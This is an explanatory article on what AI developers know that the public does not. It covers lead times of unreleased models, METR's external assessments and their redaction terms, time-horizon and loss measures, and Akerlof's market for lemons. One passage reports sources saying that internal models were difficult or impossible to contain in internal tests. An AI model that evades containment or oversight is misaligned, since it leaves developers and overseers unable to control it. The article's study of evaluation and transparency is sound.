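# What AI practitioners know that the public does not, and how this gap differs from those in other industries

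## Kinds of knowledge gap and how they are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) practitioners build AI systems or put them to use professionally, and they know things about those systems that most people do not. Some work for a developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains AI models, and may have spent months with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. Others work for deployers, such as a bank that has run an AI product for a year and knows roughly where it fails. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision has relevant facts that another lacks. Such asymmetries existed long before AI. Tobacco companies knew things about cigarettes that smokers did not, and drug companies have known things about their trials that doctors did not.

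ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from AI companies, and that the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) as the model learns the patterns in it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples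 of good work, rewards it for desirable outputs, runs tests called evaluations, and repeats these steps until the results look right.

At some point the staff start to use the model for their own work, such as writing code, producing training data or helping to build the next model. This is called internal deployment. Much of the literature keeps the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if outsiders can buy access to it. The wider definition suits the question of who knows what, because a company can use a public model in ways that no customer sees.

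Public release comes later, if at all, and usually includes a system card, in which the developer reports tests of the model's capabilities and risks. Customers then typically use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so outside researchers can examine its internals without asking permission, and the developer can't recall it. The download doesn't necessarily include the training data, so a good deal remains unknown even about open-weight models.

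One more term needs some care. The time horizon is a measure of what models can do, and it comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

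p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b·log t)))

The numbers a and b differ from model to model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. For the 80% horizon, log t = (a − log 4)/b, so it is always shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, so the odds on any one task can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so the model is being compared with a new hire rather than someone who knows the project.

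The scale has problems at the top and in the middle. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the new results, concludes that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

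### Five things that people call "the gap"

Bengio and colleagues distinguish gaps in scientific understanding from information asymmetries. The scientific gaps are things no one can yet do, such as reliably explaining why a model produced a particular output. The asymmetries involve information that developers have and others lack, such as which data went into training, which safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal evaluations. Developers also have more capable systems and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a leading model, an expense that rules out independent replication. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but add that it can also hide problematic practices, such as training on unlicensed data.

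That division is a good start, but the asymmetry half lumps together situations with different cures, and a good deal of what people call a knowledge gap is not about knowledge. It helps to split "the gap" into:

1. facts withheld;
2. systems not yet released;
3. experience that only use gives;
4. questions nobody can answer yet;
5. disagreements of value or judgement.

One investigation provides examples of nearly all of these. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR look at internal data and interview staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

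The first kind of gap consists of facts that some people know but have decided not to release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

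Unreleased systems create a different kind of gap, because outsiders cannot examine them at all. The system card for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's estimate on a similar basis was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying it had included data from models not yet launched. An outsider could not have arrived at the higher figure by studying public models, however carefully.

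Another kind of gap comes from experience with a model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standard tests) as more reliable ones. A deployer who reads a few hundred of such a model's answers might notice the problem, but someone who sees only the score would not. People can learn about it by using the model or hearing from those who have, whereas a full system card wouldn't necessarily help, even though nobody has hidden anything.

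Some questions are unresolved even for insiders. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and they can't give the sort of quantified assurance that engineers give in mature safety-critical industries. In METR's investigation, too, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to put it together. Had Anthropic published everything, the public would have benefited somewhat but would still have been as uncertain as the experts.

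Disagreements of value or judgement can survive even when both sides have read the same documents. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Values can divide people more sharply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, several rival companies supported him while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. New facts might change some of these people's minds, but how much danger to accept in exchange for speed is a value judgement rather than a fact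 that a company could disclose.

Confusing these kinds of gap can lead a company to attribute public opposition to ignorance when people understand the issue and still object. It can also lead critics to accuse a company of hiding an answer it doesn't have.

### Akerlof's used cars

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what an information asymmetry can do to a market ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The argument goes as follows, with made-up numbers.

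Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth 10,000 to their owners and half are worth 4,000. Owners know from years of driving which kind they have, but buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers value any car at 20% more than its owner does, so a good car is worth 12,000 to them and a bad one 4,800. Since they don't know which kind they are getting, they will pay at most the average, 8,400. No owner of a good car accepts that, so the good cars leave the market. Buyers realise that only bad cars remain, and the price settles between 4,000 and 4,800. For each good car that goes unsold, buyer and seller miss out on a combined gain of 2,000.

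In Akerlof's own version, no cars are sold at all, even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. He spreads quality x evenly between 0 and 2, and has owners value a car at x and buyers at 1.5x. At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars with x below p. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, owners offer every car, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. So buyers don't buy at any price. Akerlof lists some institutions that counteract this: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which give customers a way to retaliate; and licensing.

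All of this assumes that the seller knows the product's quality, which may not be true for AI. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language models in emergency settings, points out that the people who sell AI software do not necessarily understand how it works, and that engineers easily assume a large company's model must work because the company offers it. The model's developer, in turn, faces the unanswered scientific questions.

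Akerlof also considered the case where neither side knows the quality of a particular item. If buyers and sellers share the same estimates of quality, trade goes ahead. In the town above, an owner who can't judge the car values it at 7,000 on average, the buyer values it at 8,400, and every car sells. Shared ignorance therefore doesn't stop trade the way one-sided knowledge does. It can, however, lead to heavy trade in products whose faults nobody understands, and some of the harm may fall on people outside the deal. Disclosure also helps less here, since the seller has nothing decisive to disclose, and a seller who can't estimate the failure rate will struggle to price a guarantee. AI developers are probably between the two cases. They know far more than their customers about training data and internal tests, but perhaps not much more about how a model will behave in a setting no one has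 tried.

### Putting a number on a gap

Lead time is the time between a developer's first use of a capability and the public's knowledge of it, or access to it. Knowledge and access can come at very different times. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a leap in cyber capabilities, before releasing it. Lead time suits the gap that comes from unreleased systems, but it doesn't show how much better the hidden model is. If time horizons double every D months, a lead of L months corresponds to a time horizon 2^(L/D) times as long. A four-month lead is then a factor of 2 if D is four, the figure Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, and about 1.5 if D is seven, the figure Bengio and colleagues cite. (Given Fithian's result, equal factors shouldn't be read as equal steps in difficulty.) METR's chart alone also can't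 show the lead, because METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

The delay between an incident and the public learning of it has two parts. The detection lag runs from the event until the developer learns of it, and the disclosure lag runs from then until the public is told. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 1 March, the developer notices on 1 May, and the public hears on 8 May. The developer was unaware of the break-in for the first 61 of those 68 days and withheld the news for only the last seven. Both lags can be measured only for incidents that someone has found and disclosed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cautions that media reports are an incomplete measure of harm and that coverage varies considerably by theme. Average lags calculated from known incidents will tend to be too short, because they leave out cases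 that have not yet been disclosed.

A disclosure score is the share of items on a fixed list that a developer makes public. The main example is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Such a score shows whether a developer is withholding listed facts, but it is little help in judging whether the published answers are true or which of them matter. Charnock and colleagues offer 15 example questions about internal deployment, including five on governance and four on capabilities. If each question counted equally, a company that answered only the five governance questions would get a third of the marks without revealing anything about what its models can do.

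A cruder measure is the share of practitioners who agree with a survey statement minus the share of the public who do. If 70% of practitioners and 40% of the public expect AI to do more good than harm, the difference is 30 percentage points. That difference reflects values, self-interest and who happened to answer as well as knowledge, and it doesn't show which group is right. Practitioners can misjudge even their own work. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff with the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

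A forecast can at least be checked against what happened, and the difference is the forecast error. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range is roughly the bottom of METR's. By this measure Greenblatt, a well-informed outsider, was too cautious, though the comparison is inexact because METR attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

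Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an error in the opposite direction. He compares well-known forecasts, including the AI 2027 scenario and extrapolations of METR's chart, with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. The forecasts greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that the models could handle, and at OpenAI the overestimate grew between June and October 2026. Both findings could be true, because METR's speed-up rests largely on benchmarks with answers a computer can check, while Naam's data come from ordinary, messy work. The measured error of a forecast therefore depends on which outcome it is compared with, and a single forecast may be right or wrong by luck.

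## Unreleased models: how far ahead of public ones they are

The lead time of an unreleased model can cover three periods: testing after training ends, use by the developer's staff before the model is announced, and any further wait before anyone can sign up and use it. Staff lose most of their advantage in knowledge at the announcement, but they keep their advantage in access until general release, which may never come. Quoted lead times often cover different periods for different models, so they are hard to compare.

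### GPT-4 and o1

The main historical examples are two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1. According to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Knowing about either model would have been useful, because GPT-4 was more intelligent than an outsider might have expected and o1 was much better than earlier models in some areas.

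Both figures probably overstate how long OpenAI held back a finished product. They are better measures of how early staff could know what was coming. OpenAI spent some of GPT-4's seven months on post-training and safety tests, which any developer would have had to do after pre-training. For o1, Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when a system codenamed Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024, and OpenAI was presumably still developing the system for part of that time.

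### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. Buck and Anders write that this was one month after Anthropic deployed the model internally, so internal use must have begun around early March.

The public learned of Claude Mythos a little sooner than Anthropic intended. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. Its content management system made uploads public by default. In one file, a draft blog post, Anthropic said it had finished training Claude Mythos and described it as by far its most powerful model to date. It claimed that the model scored dramatically higher than Opus 4.6, its previous best, in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.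 Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that early-access customers were already trying the model.

The official announcement came on 7 April, so the leak gave the public 12 days' extra notice. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that more than 40 organisations would get access to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source systems. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, said the model could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software. The ratio doesn't mean much, because the company was describing its own product and because it compares what one model could find with what another had found. But some of the examples were very specific, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. If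 they are right, a lead of one month amounted to a large difference in capability.

Anthropic also gave some outsiders access to Mythos well before others. Early-access customers came first, then the 40 organisations, and Anthropic briefed American government agencies too. In the leaked files, Nolan found plans for a retreat at an English manor where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Most people who build or deploy AI for a living had no such access, so the important divide for Mythos was between Anthropic with its chosen partners and everyone else.

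On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, and gave vetted partners a model called Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The release came 63 days after the April announcement and about three months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview itself has not been released to the public, and Graham said Anthropic had never formally planned to make it generally available.

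Anthropic said it delayed the release because of the risk of hacking. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was partly marketing, or a cover story for not having enough computing power to serve the public. The leaked draft gives some support to the second suggestion, because in it Anthropic described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Both reasons could be real. The cost of running a given model tends to fall, but the dangers are likely to grow as models get more capable, so if danger was the main reason, later leads should be longer.

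### Models that stay inside

Anthropic disclosed a strong internal model, "Model 2", in a risk report in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff were using it heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding, longer agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though it was smaller than the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company had no plans to release the model and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

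METR's November investigation added a Model 3 and a Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. The investigators also found an unreleased model from 2022, so keeping models unreleased is not new.

The public therefore learned of Model 2 within two months of the end of its training, but learned very little about what it could do. One reason is that Anthropic itself was struggling to measure the model's abilities. Its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer picked up improvements between models, and it said this made it less confident in its risk assessment.

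OpenAI has also held models back. In August it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, and it released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). It then postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, for professional use and for building into other products. Holding a model back therefore doesn't necessarily widen the gap between unreleased and public models, because a later version may be released soon afterwards. However, the version numbers don't show whether GPT-6.2 is as capable as the model OpenAI held back.

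### The mathematics claims

The most striking public evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, with help from a research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Exame reports that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. This check leaves little room for error as long as the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, but it can't show how much of the work was Claude's.

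The verification of OpenAI's results is more mixed. OpenAI briefed reporters on 8 September about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models (Fortune, 2026). In October it published hundreds of manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reported that many came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results without them. Many of the results therefore have a strong check, while the rest await review by mathematicians. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, when Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) cited it as a sign of how powerful internal models had become.

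Proofs are unusually good evidence because outsiders can check them without access to the model that helped produce them. They set a minimum for what the model and the mathematicians working with it can achieve. They are much weaker evidence of typical performance, because companies choose which results to publish, and a model that proves a famous theorem may still be unreliable at running a software project.

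### The lead times side by side

The table starts from the earliest useful date. It omits the time between the end of training and first internal use because none of these accounts gives both dates for the same model.

| Model | Clock starts | Until the public knew of it | Until general release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training | No separate figure | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
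| o1 | November 2023, when Q* existed | No separate figure | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, around early March 2026 | About 3 weeks (leak) or 1 month (announcement) | Never; about 3 months to Fable 5, from the same class | Buck and Anders; Nolan; Fortune |
| Model 2 | End of training, July 2026 | Under 2 months | No release planned | The Indian Express; Axios |
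| Model 3 | End of training, August to September 2026 | About 3 months at most | Unreleased on 5 November | The Indian Express |
| Model 4 | End of training, September to October 2026 | About 2 months at most | Unreleased on 5 November | The Indian Express |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning, August 2026 | Already public | Under 5 weeks to first release | Axios; Axios |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No date | No date | Put off; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Exame |
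| OpenAI's mathematics model | Publication of the manuscripts, October 2026 | Already public | Unreleased on 24 November | Mills |

In every 2026 case where both dates are available, the public waited no more than about three months to hear about a model. The wait to use one varies far more, and for several models it has no known end. The table is biased, though, because it can only include models whose existence is public, so any that a developer has kept secret for longer are missing.

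### Do employees learn much before outsiders do?

Buck and Anders argue that AI company employees now have only a small head start. Buck compares having a job at a leading AI company, with the private information that comes with it, to seeing now everything he would know some months in the future. If he cared only about learning things that help make AI go well, he guesses he would be indifferent between the two at 2.5 months, which he says is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked.

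Buck thinks the most valuable inside information is about safety work, such as how a company trains a model's character, which problems tend to come up and how staff deal with them. He ranks model capabilities second. He puts algorithms last, partly because people can already learn much about how training works from open-weight models, which aren't far behind.

Competition seems to limit how long AI companies keep new capabilities private. OpenAI once had a big enough lead to hold back GPT-4 for seven months, but that lead has shrunk, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could do the same today. Companies therefore tend to release a model fairly soon after they finish training and testing it, so outsiders learn what it can do not much later than the staff. Employees must also wait like everyone else for solid news of rivals' models, and their own employer keeps some projects from them. ChatGPT's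 success seems to have surprised even people who had worked on it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than many employees of American AI companies had expected.

The events of 2026 support the argument about knowledge better than the one about competition. Buck and Anders, writing after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, point out that the published results gave outside researchers some idea of the model's capabilities even though they couldn't use it. But Axios reported in April that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies, and The Decoder had already reported that a new OpenAI model codenamed Spud had finished pre-training. Anthropic therefore had a close rival and still made the public wait another two months for Fable 5. If several developers hold back similar models at about the same time, none of them loses much by waiting.

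There are two other reasons to think 2.5 months is too low for most people. First, Buck is an outsider, but he talks to staff at these companies all the time and hears the rumours. He acknowledges that the answer would differ for many readers, and n must be much larger for someone who relies on newspapers. Second, test results are a limited substitute for using a model, as the study of warm-sounding models in the previous section illustrates.

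Buck and Anders expected the small lead to shrink in the near term, but thought it might grow a lot if AI sped up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead of its competitors. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for its own research. They said regulation might counteract this, and mentioned a California law that requires regular reports on the risks of internal models.

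### What METR could see

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. They also let METR read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and gave it non-public information about capabilities and internal use. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, overlapping with the weeks when, by Buck and Anders' dating, Anthropic started using Mythos Preview.

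METR's executive summary does not address whether the hidden models were much better than the public ones, and METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Its headline findings are about risk, so they neither support nor refute Buck and Anders' view of capabilities.

The terms of access would also have made it easy to hide a large lead. A company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR explicitly noted such changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a standard that a striking benchmark score might not have met. METR also says it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly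 relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, though they received a courtesy draft a week before publication. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve certain evaluation reports. The absence of a reported lead is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one, although none of this shows that any of the four companies hid a lead.

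METR's later investigation at Anthropic is more helpful, though it covers only one company. METR saw benchmark scores for the unreleased models, conducted about 15 interviews and wrote a report that was roughly 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted parts of it. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. Even with these limits, the report reveals enough about the internal models to show that Anthropic's progress doesn't fit a pattern of a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at the public models could argue for that pattern.

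The trend line shows the pace of improvement, not the size of the lead, because an unreleased model can be exactly on the line and still be months ahead of anything public. The staff polls are the closest thing to a direct comparison. People using Anthropic's best internal model in October reported about twice the productivity gain that staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives such polls very little weight, for the reasons in the previous section, but they at least suggest that staff felt a real difference.

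### The testimony of November 2026

Mills reported the boldest claim about the size of the lead on the news site Axios on 24 November. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than anything they had released. They said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. However, Mills also reports that the internal models have not yet reached the point of surpassing people in virtually every field.

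In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. Neither reply establishes how powerful the unreleased models are.

It seems safe to accept that both companies have unreleased models which their own staff consider much better than the public ones, and that the arguments about whether to release them are real. Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and other evidence supports some of what they describe. METR confirmed that Anthropic has unreleased models, Anthropic described Model 2 as an improvement, and anyone can check the mathematics.

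"Far more powerful" is harder to assess because it has no unit. It could mean a much longer time horizon, a few spectacular results in mathematics or a general impression from daily use. Mills's sources also aren't a random sample of employees, since the most worried have the most reason to talk to a reporter. Their accounts may not be independent either. Colleagues discuss the same models and hear the same rumours, so 24 people could be repeating what far fewer observed. According to Buck and Anders, an employee of one company knows about the other's models mostly through gossip.

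The timing also makes the comparison harder. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only a week before the article appeared, and some sources may have had an older public model in mind. A company that sells AI, or its own shares, also benefits from a reputation for having something extraordinary that it hasn't released. But this is a weaker reason to doubt these sources than to doubt an official announcement, because they accused executives of being out of touch with the risks and said they feared that profits would take priority over safety.

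### Whether the lead has grown since spring

There is little sign that the delay before the public learns a model exists has grown. The public heard about Mythos Preview roughly a month after staff began using it, and about Models 2, 3 and 4 between a few days and three months after Anthropic finished training them. Because these delays are measured from different starting points, a modest increase is possible but would be hard to prove. The quality of the information has arguably got worse. Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview but made a few general remarks about Model 2, and most of what METR learned about the later models is redacted.

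The lead in access has probably grown. In spring the public waited about three months for a model of the Mythos class. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and doesn't plan to release it, OpenAI put off GPT-6.1 Astra, and by November staff at both companies were debating whether to keep their best models in-house permanently. This is uncertain because both companies have kept releasing other models, and nobody outside the companies knows how close those come to the ones they held back.

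The difference in capability between unreleased and public models may have grown even if the delay in months hasn't. If a developer's models gain r points a year on some index and the public is L months behind, the gap is r × L/12 points. On a hypothetical index where models used to gain 10 points a year, a three-month delay meant a gap of 2.5 points. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which would make the gap 4.75 points for the same delay. Infobae gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to a gap of 3.75 to 7 points. Anthropic would have to roughly halve the delay to keep the gap at 2.5 points.

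This calculation compares the present with the time before October 2025, and some of the acceleration had surely happened by spring. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The calculation is still the best reason to think that the lead has grown in the sense that matters most, and it does not depend on anonymous sources.

Companies can also get ahead of the public by running the same model with more computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is offhand, but even a much smaller multiple would mean that the public gets less from a released model than the staff do.

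The lead has probably grown since spring at Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly in access and capability. The evidence is better for Anthropic, because METR has seen its unreleased models' scores. For OpenAI, the evidence is one postponed model, the mathematics and Mills's sources. There is hardly any recent evidence either way for Google and Meta. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. If the companies let it publish how their internal models compare with their public ones, outsiders would no longer have to guess how large the lead is.

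## What practitioners do not know about their own systems

Staff at an AI developer can use a new model months before the public can, but they may not know everything it can do, because nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design. The developer trains the model, tests it on tasks that seem important, and may miss an ability that no one thought to test. Professionals who use AI every day can be wrong about how much it helps them, and organisations that buy it may have little information beyond the seller's description.

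### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives figures for how well each of the company's models predicts text after pre-training. Developers normally keep these figures private.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To score a model, OpenAI takes text that it kept out of the training data and looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really did come next. The penalty for that token is −log p, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average penalty over all N tokens:

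L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, as Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. A loss L is easier to picture as e^(−L), the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token. The conversion below assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
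|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, not named | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which falls sharply when a model gives the correct token a very low probability. If a model gives the correct token a 90% probability in one place and 10% in another, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. The percentages apply only to computer code, because OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, and they would be different for novels or news.

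### Why developers can track the loss but not foresee the abilities

Researchers have known for years that loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers add computing power and data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But this is a forecast of general strength, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He says of the capabilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

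Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on noticing a security flaw, and that a new model raises the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from nearly useless to very good at an important task, but the average loss falls by only 0.001 × ln 90, or about 0.0045. That is 3% of the 0.15 difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. Slightly better guesses about where programmers put their brackets could lower the loss by the same amount.

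Long tasks also make new abilities hard to predict. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time, if every step has to be right and errors are independent. At 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability, and to predict it, a developer would need to know how many steps each task has.

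Practitioners find it hard to predict a model's score even on ordinary multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined five families of models on twelve such tests. The score is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model whose probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40% will still get the question wrong if its probability for one of the wrong answers rises to 45%. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore also has to forecast the probability of each wrong answer.

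OpenAI's experience with mathematics is consistent with this. Its researchers had been looking for the ability to solve open problems, and had been giving such problems to their models for more than a year. Pachocki reports that the groundbreaking results began only once they upgraded to the model at about 0.76, and he describes watching the solutions arrive one after another as deeply surreal.

Insiders have also been surprised by disappointing models. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* summarised press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all found the results of recent large training runs disappointing. One of the models was OpenAI's Orion, released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself considered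 GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The press reports relied on unnamed sources, and Josh You was judging OpenAI's view from outside the company. But companies rarely spend so much on a training run if they expect disappointing results.

ChatGPT's reception surprised its developers in a different way. OpenAI released it in November 2022 as a "research preview", when programmers could already use closely related models. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four people who had worked on it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expected it to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public, and his colleague Jan Leike said he would like to understand better what was driving its success. They knew the model about as well as anyone could, but they misjudged how millions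 of strangers would react to a convenient way of talking to it, which they could not have learned by testing the model.

### How much the loss figures reveal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and technology, notes that he proposed no first limit and no date. The idea depends on how much loss reveals about a model, and he lists four weaknesses himself:

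- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about.
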